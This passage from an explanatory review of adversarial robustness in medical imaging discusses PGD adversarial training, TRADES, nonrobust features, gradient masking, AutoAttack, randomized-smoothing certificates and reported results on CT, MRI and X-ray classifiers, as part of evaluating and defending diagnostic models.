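The fourth step of the procedure treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights can change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, justifies this when the loss is smooth and one alteration is worse than all others. A slight change in the weights then moves the worst alteration slightly or not at all, and a slight move near a maximum hardly affects the loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient calculated with the worst alteration held fixed.

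Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Their loss has kinks, but Mądry and colleagues expect these to matter little because training almost never lands on one. Several alterations can also tie for worst, which is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

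When two alterations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient of only one can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the losses are 1 + 2a + b and 1 − 2a + b, where a and b are changes to two weights and both start at 0. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 times this gradient, taken against it, gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1, which lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.3. The worst-case loss therefore rises from 1 to 1.3, and a shorter step would also raise it. The same step against the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers both losses to 0.9.

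As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues look for the best combination of gradients from several adversarial examples, a method that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts to text. On CIFAR-10, the method made networks robust faster early in training and was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks that combine two standard components, rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

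PGD may also fail to find the worst alteration. It climbs until the loss stops rising, which can happen at a local maximum below the highest loss in the permitted set. The loss it reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case, and a falling training loss does not prove that the network is becoming safe. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which a poor solution to the inner problem yields a zero gradient, so training cannot proceed.

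Support for PGD comes from experiments in which Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated alterations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but they accept that isolated alterations with much higher losses may exist.

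### TRADES

The min-max objective gives the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added that control with a method called TRADES. They start from an exact identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an alteration within ε can flip. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 60% has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 30%. TRADES has one loss term for each kind of error. In the form that Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used for medical images, the loss is

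CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*))

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and δ* is the worst alteration that PGD finds. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the alteration changes the network's probabilities and is zero if they stay the same. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the network gives it a probability of 0.9 on the original X-ray and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the loss is 0.33, most of it from the divergence. With β = 5 the loss is 1.24, nearly all of it from the divergence, so training will mainly push the two predictions to agree.

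Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, so a developer has to measure the trade-off for each task.

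At a very high β, the easiest way for a model to keep its predictions consistent is to give every patient the same one. On the intensive care data of Harutyunyan and colleagues, where 13.2% of patients died, a model that predicted survival for everyone would have clean and robust accuracies of 86.8%. No attack could change its predictions, but it would be useless because it would miss every death. When a disease is rare, the developer should therefore track sensitivity under attack as well as robust accuracy.

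The divergence term does not depend on the label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images. This may suit hospitals, which usually have many more scans than expert annotations.

Other variants change the images used in training. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image and adds a penalty for differences among the network's outputs for the original, the attacked image and a randomly modified copy. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) trains on clean and attacked images together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation, the layers that rescale signals inside the network. The separation protects accuracy on clean images, but a hospital cannot know which images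 someone has altered, so it needs a single setting that is both accurate and robust.

### Choosing ε and paying for it

The linear example shows that the choice of ε determines which evidence the model may use. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.15 discards 100 informative features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right perturbation set depends on the domain.

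Medical studies have often set ε by other means. Mouton and colleagues used 4/255, a common value for photographs. For X-rays and lung ultrasound, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose the value at which an ordinary model's accuracy under attack began to fall. That value reflects where one model becomes fragile and may be unrelated to how much images vary in a hospital. For mammograms, they followed an earlier study that had obtained a more stable model with a small ε. Their values were 2 for X-rays, 0.3 for ultrasound and 0.15 for mammograms, which are hard to interpret without the norm and the pixel scale.

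A developer who wants reliability could instead set ε from variation measured directly, for example by imaging a test object repeatedly on each scanner. For protection against tampering, the largest change that radiologists fail to notice is the better guide.

Each PGD step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes about eight times as long with seven PGD steps and about eleven times as long with the ten that Mouton and colleagues use. Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower, though they cite later algorithms that remove most of the extra time. Testing every combination of four values of ε and three of β with ten-step PGD would take about as much computation as 132 ordinary training runs. The finished model takes no longer to process a scan than one trained the ordinary way.

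### Nonrobust features

The weak features in the worked example are useful but nonrobust, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines these terms. A feature is a function g that turns an input x into a number. It is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, nonrobust feature meets only the first condition. In the example, the attack lowers the average for each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.05 and the average for the strong feature from 1 to 0.85.

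On this account, a network is vulnerable because it has learned real patterns in the data. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs slightly so that an ordinary network mistook each for a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to any person. A new network trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10% and normal training 95.3%. When they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong class, the new network still scored 43.7%. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

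They also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network, which supports the view that robust optimisation works by keeping the network from using certain features.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets. A network trained only on nonrobust features reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on nine-class tissue slide classification, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Nonrobust features are therefore informative in medical images too, at least at the 32 by 32 pixel resolution they used.

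The account is probably incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. In small artificial networks with 100 features, 70 of them nonrobust by design, adversarial training dropped exactly those 70. But Elimadi had made the nonrobust features 30 times weaker than the others, so the result is close to what the linear formula would predict. The experiment does not establish how real networks behave, and Elimadi calls the origin of adversarial examples an open area of research.

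### The conflict with accuracy

If nonrobust features carry real information, a model that stops using them should lose accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this loss can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others each agree with it only weakly but together predict it very accurately. An attacker can reverse all the weak features. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − d has a robust accuracy of at most 19d. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%, and at 96% it cannot exceed 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task.

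The theorem proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show that reading X-rays is one of them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) offers broader but weaker evidence. Among 18 networks for classifying photographs, smaller alterations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones, but the networks also differed in design. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

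The source of the labels may indicate which case applies. When the labels are radiologists' own readings, they come from people who ignore tiny pixel changes, so an accurate and robust solution probably exists, even if training fails to find it. When the label is a later event, such as death within a year, nobody has shown that visible signs are enough to predict it. The most accurate model may then depend on patterns that no person can see, and making it robust could permanently reduce its accuracy.

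The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, and reduced it when they had many. With few examples, training the network to ignore tiny changes supplies information that the data lack. For medical scans, however, Han, Nebelung and colleagues report that accuracy fell more on small datasets. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task, and a hospital with little data cannot count on it.

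### The argument for a reliability safeguard

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues present robust training as a way to make diagnosis reliable under attack and when equipment or patients change. Han, Nebelung and colleagues add that it brings a model's reasoning closer to what clinicians expect. These claims combine four premises, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

| Premise | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
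|---|---|---|
| The perturbation set covers the changes that matter | Repeat scans of the same patients, and copies of a scan processed by different software, differ by amounts inside the set | Most of the ordinary changes that cause errors lie outside the set |
| Training achieves a low worst-case loss on new patients | Several strong attacks find few errors in patients the model has never seen | Robust accuracy is much lower on new patients than on training patients, or a better attack finds many more errors |
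| The discarded features are ones clinicians would not trust | The discarded features stop predicting disease at other hospitals | They keep their value elsewhere, or include recognised signs of disease |
| A smoother model gives more meaningful explanations | Clinicians who see the explanations catch more of the model's mistakes | The explanations look as convincing when the model is wrong as when it is right |

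Robust optimisation defends against tampering if the perturbation set covers the changes an attacker can make and the model's worst-case loss over that set is low. The same two conditions are enough for reliability under ordinary variation that falls inside the set. For changes outside it, such as a move to a new hospital, the argument for reliability rests on the claim about discarded features.

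*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as effective at least against the type of perturbation used in training. An ε limit excludes blur, rotation and most differences between hospitals. Robust training may not be worthwhile even when the permitted set covers the changes that occur. In the linear example, the set includes every random change of 0.15, yet the ordinary classifier handles those changes better. Worst-case training helps when the harmful changes in a hospital are coordinated, as when a new scanner setting shifts many features in the same direction.

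**Worst-case loss on new patients.** Training lowers the loss on the training patients under the attack used in training, but the improvement may not extend to new patients or other attacks. Tsipras and colleagues cite research showing that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. Mouton and colleagues used results on held-out attacked images to decide when to stop training, which guards against a network that becomes robust only on the images it has seen. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, which would not satisfy this premise.

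**Discarded features.** Robust training selects features by their strength relative to ε, regardless of whether they reflect disease. In the linear example, this helps if the 100 weak features reflect the texture of one hospital's scanner and carry no information elsewhere. At a new hospital, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 76% because it still adds up 100 sources of noise, while the robust classifier stays at 84%. Robust training does harm if the strong feature is the misleading one, like the bright side markers that Zech and colleagues found. When that feature stops being informative, the robust classifier falls to 50% and the ordinary one only to 76%.

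Evidence is needed to establish which case is more common in medicine. Mouton and colleagues found that networks trained only on nonrobust features usually did little better than chance on artificially degraded images, which suggests that such features are fragile to more than adversarial changes, but they did not test images from other hospitals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that nonrobust features are useful for prediction on natural data even though people cannot recognise them. Some may be faint signs of real disease. A clinician might reasonably distrust a pattern that nobody can see but still want the more accurate model, and Mouton and colleagues note that it is unclear which option users would prefer.

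**Explanations.** A common explanation of an image model is a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to how strongly the output or the loss depends on it. Robust training changes these maps for a reason that the linear formula makes clear. For a small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x, y) + ε · Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|

plus a term for curvature. Training therefore shrinks the input gradient, and a pixel keeps a large gradient only if it earns its cost. In the worked example, 91% of the ordinary classifier's total weight lies on the 100 weak features, so its map would look like noise. All of the robust classifier's weight lies on the strong one. Han, Nebelung and colleagues warn that too much smoothing can also remove details that separate one disease from another.

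They had six radiologists rate saliency maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the best average is still only slightly above the middle of the scale. The ratings also measure whether a map points to the disease, not whether it helps a radiologist notice that the model is wrong. A map could highlight the heart correctly while the model overestimates its size.

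Ilyas and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect some benefit. If a model relies on patterns that people cannot see, an explanation that makes sense to a clinician must leave out part of what the model uses. The ordinary classifier's noisy map accurately shows how that classifier works. Tidying the map afterwards would hide the classifier's reliance on these patterns, whereas robust training changes the model itself. Testing whether clinicians benefit would require a reading study in which radiologists see correct and incorrect model outputs, with and without the maps, and researchers count how many errors the radiologists overrule.

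## Checking that a claimed robustness is real

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM looked robust until PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed the worst alteration. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, whereas one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

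Few defences have met that burden. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that researchers soon find the tests behind most new defences wrong or incomplete. They also estimated that for every paper that re-tests existing defences, ten propose new ones. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an independent party has tested the model it is buying by attacking it.

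### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that points towards a higher loss. Some defences make the gradient useless to PGD but leave the adversarial examples in place, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero, PGD makes no progress, and the tester records near-perfect robustness. But a change from 23 to 25 moves the rounded value from 16 to 32, so the defence enlarges a change of 2 grey levels to 16.

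Very confident networks can mask their gradients by accident. If a network scores "pneumonia" 200 points above "no pneumonia", the probability of no pneumonia is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores this as zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero. Dividing both scores by 100 does not change the network's answer, but it raises the probability to 0.12, and the gradient is no longer zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a photograph classifier whose gradient had vanished for almost every pixel. Rescaling its scores made PGD effective again.

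Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all claiming white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the group broke six completely and one partly. For a step such as rounding or JPEG compression, they ran the real defence to get the model's answer but calculated the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. For defences that resize or crop the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Against these attacks, compression, cropping and similar treatments of the input gave no protection. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

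Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one, as FGSM did in Pal and colleagues' comparison on chest X-rays.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. One of the nine defences kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on images transferred from another model. A better white-box attack reduced it to 30%.
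- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not make the attack more successful.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited.

The last sign is conclusive evidence of a faulty attack. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can replace a patient's X-ray with any other image, including one to which the model gives a different answer. The attack should therefore always succeed unless the model gives every image the same answer. Carlini and colleagues add a stricter check. If every pixel may change by half its range, any image can be turned into the same uniform grey, and the model must then give all patients the same answer. Its robust accuracy at that ε cannot exceed the share of patients in the most common class, which is 90% for a test set where 90% of patients are healthy.

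Compression defences have continued to appear. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports on one that compresses and restores each image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under white-box PGD, which is already suspicious because an attack should not raise accuracy. A black-box attack reduced it to 48.76%, and an attack that replaced the compressor's gradient with that of a stand-in network reduced it to 0.98%.

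The absence of these signs proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences that mask gradients show none of the five. The results of Curl and colleagues also follow the expected order: one-step attacks succeeded 91.5% of the time, many-step attacks other than their combined one at least 97.7%, and most black-box attacks less often. Yet the networks they attacked had never learned the medical tasks, a flaw that none of the five checks would reveal.

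### Attacks designed for the defence

A tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and build an attack around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen published defences. The procedure is to read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, write a loss function that gradient descent can optimise, run the attack, and revise it based on what went wrong. No fixed program can replace this work, because each defence may fail differently.

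Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. The confidential network design that Bortsova and colleagues recommend meets the first condition poorly, because a hospital would have to retrain and revalidate the diagnostic model after a leak, which takes much longer than changing a password.

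Attacks need checking too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The first version of their report contained a bug that made the alterations ten times larger than allowed. A tester can catch this by checking that each image's alteration is within ε before counting it as a success.

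### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, because testers often choose PGD's settings badly. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- **PGD with cross-entropy loss.** The program sets the step size itself. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. It then resumes from the best image so far.
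- **PGD with a rescaled loss.** This version divides the gap between the correct score and a wrong one by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect on it.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, then checks whether it is within ε.
- **Square Attack.** This is a black-box attack that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradient, so masking does not stop it.

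An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified, as few as 20% could be correctly classified under both.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Adversarially trained networks held up much better. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and a TRADES model fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

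The standard version does not work for many medical models. Its rescaled loss needs the third and fourth highest scores, but a model that classifies cases as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" produces only two. Dividing the gap between those two scores by its own size would always give 1 or −1, which provides no useful gradient. Testers have to use another loss, such as the unscaled difference between the two scores, and should state which one in any report on a two-class model. Models with random components also need a different version, which averages gradients over repeated runs.

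Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy, so it is too harsh for ranking them. The same paper cites criticism that AutoAttack's results depend on image resolution.

### What to look for in a report

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack for one network that reads skin images. This figure is meaningless without ε, and readers can compare it with another study's figure only if several other details match. The table draws mainly on the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any checklist mechanically.

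| A report should state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The norm, ε and the pixel scale | The same ε allows different changes on different scales |
| Input resolution | More pixels give an attacker more small changes to add up |
| Number and size of steps | If doubling the steps lowers robust accuracy, the attack had not finished |
| Number of restarts | PGD can stall from one starting point; ten or more random starts have worked well |
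| Clean accuracy and sensitivity | High robust accuracy can hide missed cases |
| Robust accuracy at several values of ε | The curve should fall steadily and reach zero |
| Number of test patients | A small test set leaves a wide margin of error |
| Attacks designed for this defence | Standard attacks may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness |
| Code and trained weights | Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding defences than attacking them |

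An attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, so the number of steps is not a realistic limit on an attack. A model that withstands only the shorter attack is therefore not robust.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the model's answer. Exact analysis of a network's internal calculations becomes too slow for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this analysis by building a new classifier around the network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

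Let pA be the probability that the network gives the commonest answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every alteration with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take σ = 0.25 with pixels running from 0 to 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

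R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The proof for two classes bounds how far an alteration can lower the probability of a "pneumonia" answer, given only that the network gives that answer on 90% of noisy copies. In the worst case, the network divides the images by a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration, and an alteration of length d lowers the probability to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). The probability is still 68% at d = 0.2 and reaches 50% only at d = 0.32. For any other network that also starts at 90%, the probability stays at least as high, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's design.

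The certified region is small. Spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray, a length of 0.32 is

0.32/224 ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.36/255 per pixel

The certificate also covers a change of one grey level in about 6,700 pixels, or of 81 levels in a single pixel, but not a change of two grey levels in every pixel, which has a length of 1.76. Certifying this larger change with 100,000 noisy copies would require the network to give the same answer on every copy. It would also require σ of at least 0.46, or noise of about 118 grey levels, which could hide a faint nodule.

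Smoothing also lowers accuracy and adds computing time. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified correct answers for only 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds, so a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would need more than 30 hours of computing per day on the same hardware. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images.

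Newer methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten and removes the need to train on noisy images, a step that can reduce accuracy on clean ones. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the certificate in a single pass. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing estimates pA from samples, so up to about 0.1% of certificates may be false, and argues that this is too many where a guarantee must be absolute. This matters less in diagnosis, because models misread far more than one patient in 1,000 even without an attack.

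### What a certificate promises a patient

If a hospital's smoothed classifier labels an X-ray as normal with a certified radius of 0.32, the doctor knows that even if someone altered the image by less than 0.32 on its way from the scanner, the original would have received the same label. This guarantee applies to the individual patient, whereas robust accuracy describes a test set.

A certified reading may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate shows only how much an input can be altered without changing the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A classifier that called every X-ray normal would receive a certificate for every patient, including those with pneumonia. A certificate also does not reveal whether someone has already made a larger alteration, in which case it may certify the attacker's answer. Cullen and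 colleagues add that rotations and shifts usually fall outside the certified region, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search for a successful attack.

Certified medical results from 2025 and 2026 cover more than diagnosis. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) set out to certify calibration. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it is correct for 80% of the patients to whom it assigns 80% confidence. The researchers grouped predictions by confidence on 11 medical image tasks and calculated an upper limit on each group's calibration error under any alteration with an l2 length of up to 0.1. The limit is the sum of the error on clean images, an allowance for the number of patients, and the maximum alteration length times the steepest confidence gradient in the group.

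On data similar to the validation set, the limit held for 90% to 99% of groups, depending on the model and the attack. It held less often on three datasets whose test images differed from the validation images, falling to as few as 23% of groups with a ResNet-18. The limits are also loose. For the two smaller transformers on similar data, the average gap between the limit and the measured error was 0.32 to 0.50. With a gap of 0.4, a group with 80% confidence might have an accuracy of only 40% and still be within its limit. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that they approximate the greatest change in confidence by the gradient at the original image. The gradient can be steeper nearby, so the result is an estimate rather than a strict proof.

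*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. It returns the model's most common answer across noisy copies of the image. The question stays fixed, so the certificate covers changes to the pixels but not to the question's wording.

### The probability of failure

For unintended changes to an image, a developer may care more about how often the model fails than whether it can fail. Zhang and colleagues assessed this on tissue slides from the MedMNIST collection, using an average measure they call probabilistic robustness. Besides blur and changes in saturation, they tested pixelation and changes in staining and brightness. Brightening the images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 62.84%, and darkening them reduced it to 76.83%. ResNet-50 was about six percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18 under defocus and about five under brightening,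 but no more accurate under changed saturation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this measure is more practical than worst-case robustness, but they ran no worst-case attack for comparison. They also do not state how strong the corruptions were or how many random versions of each image they tested, so a hospital cannot tell whether its own microscopes would cause similar losses. An average of 77% could mean that the model fails on 23% of the versions of every slide, in which case taking another image would often help, or that it always fails on the same 23% of slides, in which case another image would not help. A report should therefore show how failures are distributed across patients.

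The number of trials limits what random testing can establish. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A developer who sees no failure in about 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the trials resemble the changes that occur in use. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 failures in 100,000 scans. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

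Random trials cannot rule out an adversarial example. In the linear X-ray model, a patient at 45% is more than 100 standard deviations from the threshold under random changes of two grey levels. Even a billion trials would find nothing, although the chosen alteration crosses the threshold. Randomised smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random trials only by replacing the network with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. If 1,000 copies with noise of σ = 0.25 all give the answer the tester had picked beforehand, then pA is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence and R is 0.69. That guarantee applies only to the majority vote, and the network on its own could still have an adversarial example much closer to the image.

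### Choosing the measure

To test robustness to electronic noise and motion blur, evaluators should estimate the probability that the model fails at the noise and blur levels measured on the hospital's own equipment. For tampering, they should test the model against attacks designed for it, and also obtain a robustness certificate if this is feasible at a useful perturbation radius.

Carlini and colleagues show why worst-case testing is also useful for finding rare accidental failures. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it. If a strong search finds no failure, that is evidence that random changes within the same limit are also unlikely to cause one, whatever their distribution.

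Small perturbation sets, such as a few rotations and compression settings, need neither measure, because the developer can test every version. This can also work for unit errors. In an intensive care record with 912 entries, trying three plausible conversion mistakes for each entry takes 2,736 runs. Allowing two mistakes at once raises the number to about 3.7 million, so the developer has to search for the worst case again.

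## What robust training costs and gains in medical tasks

On everyday photographs, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy. Medical studies mostly find the same gain, but the loss of clean accuracy they report ranges from unmeasurable to so large that the network does worse than guessing. Much of this variation comes from how researchers trained and tested the networks.

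### Gains under attack

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. All three were based on VGG16, a standard pre-trained network. For the robust versions, half of each training batch consisted of images altered by seven-step PGD, with ε between 0.002 and 0.004. The table gives accuracy at a test ε of 0.002, which is half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

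| Training and test images | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 34.6% | 30.0% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary, PGD | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Robust, FGSM | 70.8% | 64.3% | 88.6% |
| Robust, PGD | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

A third attack, a variant of PGD with smaller steps, gave nearly the same results as PGD. Robust training recovered 84% of the accuracy that the CT network had lost to PGD, 73% for the mammogram network and 91% for the MRI network. The benefit shrank as the test ε grew, and Joel and colleagues call their results "far from satisfactory". They do not tabulate the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so any loss of accuracy from robust training on those images is unknown.

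The accuracies under attack are probably too high. At ε = 0.006, the ordinary mammogram and MRI networks scored 23.57% and 6.36% under PGD, which are exactly their error rates on unaltered images (100 − 76.43 and 100 − 93.64). The attack most likely pushed each image away from the network's own answer instead of the correct one. With two classes, this also turns wrong answers into right ones. If so, both networks' true robust accuracy would be zero, and the robust networks' figures could be too high by as much as their error rates on unaltered images.

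The same flaw affects comparisons between types of scan. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004 as evidence of fragility. The MRI figure is probably the lowest only because that network made the fewest mistakes to begin with.

Joel and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network. It lost only 4 percentage points at ε = 0.002, and they concluded that medical networks are more fragile. But their CT and MRI images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the photographs 32 by 32, so the attacker could alter 49 times as many pixels in the medical images. They acknowledge that earlier medical results on adversarial training were mixed. Hirano and colleagues, for example, found that it generally did not make networks for skin, retinal and chest images more robust. Joel and colleagues suggest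 that differences in training method may explain the mixed results, such as whether the training attack takes one step or many.

Attacks can also be useful without robust training. Joel and colleagues used attacks to find the 20% of test images whose classification could be changed by the smallest alterations, and set these images aside for a radiologist. On the remaining images, the ordinary network's accuracy rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammograms and 98.8% for MRI. The MRI images they set aside contained about 85% of the network's errors on MRI. They did not compare this method with the simpler one of referring the images on which the network was least confident.

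### Accuracy on unaltered scans

Han, Nebelung and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, one with a single set of batch normalisation layers and one with separate sets for clean and attacked images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets, with 191,027 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, 3,081 knee MRI slices, and 6,691 patches cut from lung CT scans. The training attack used ten PGD steps with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

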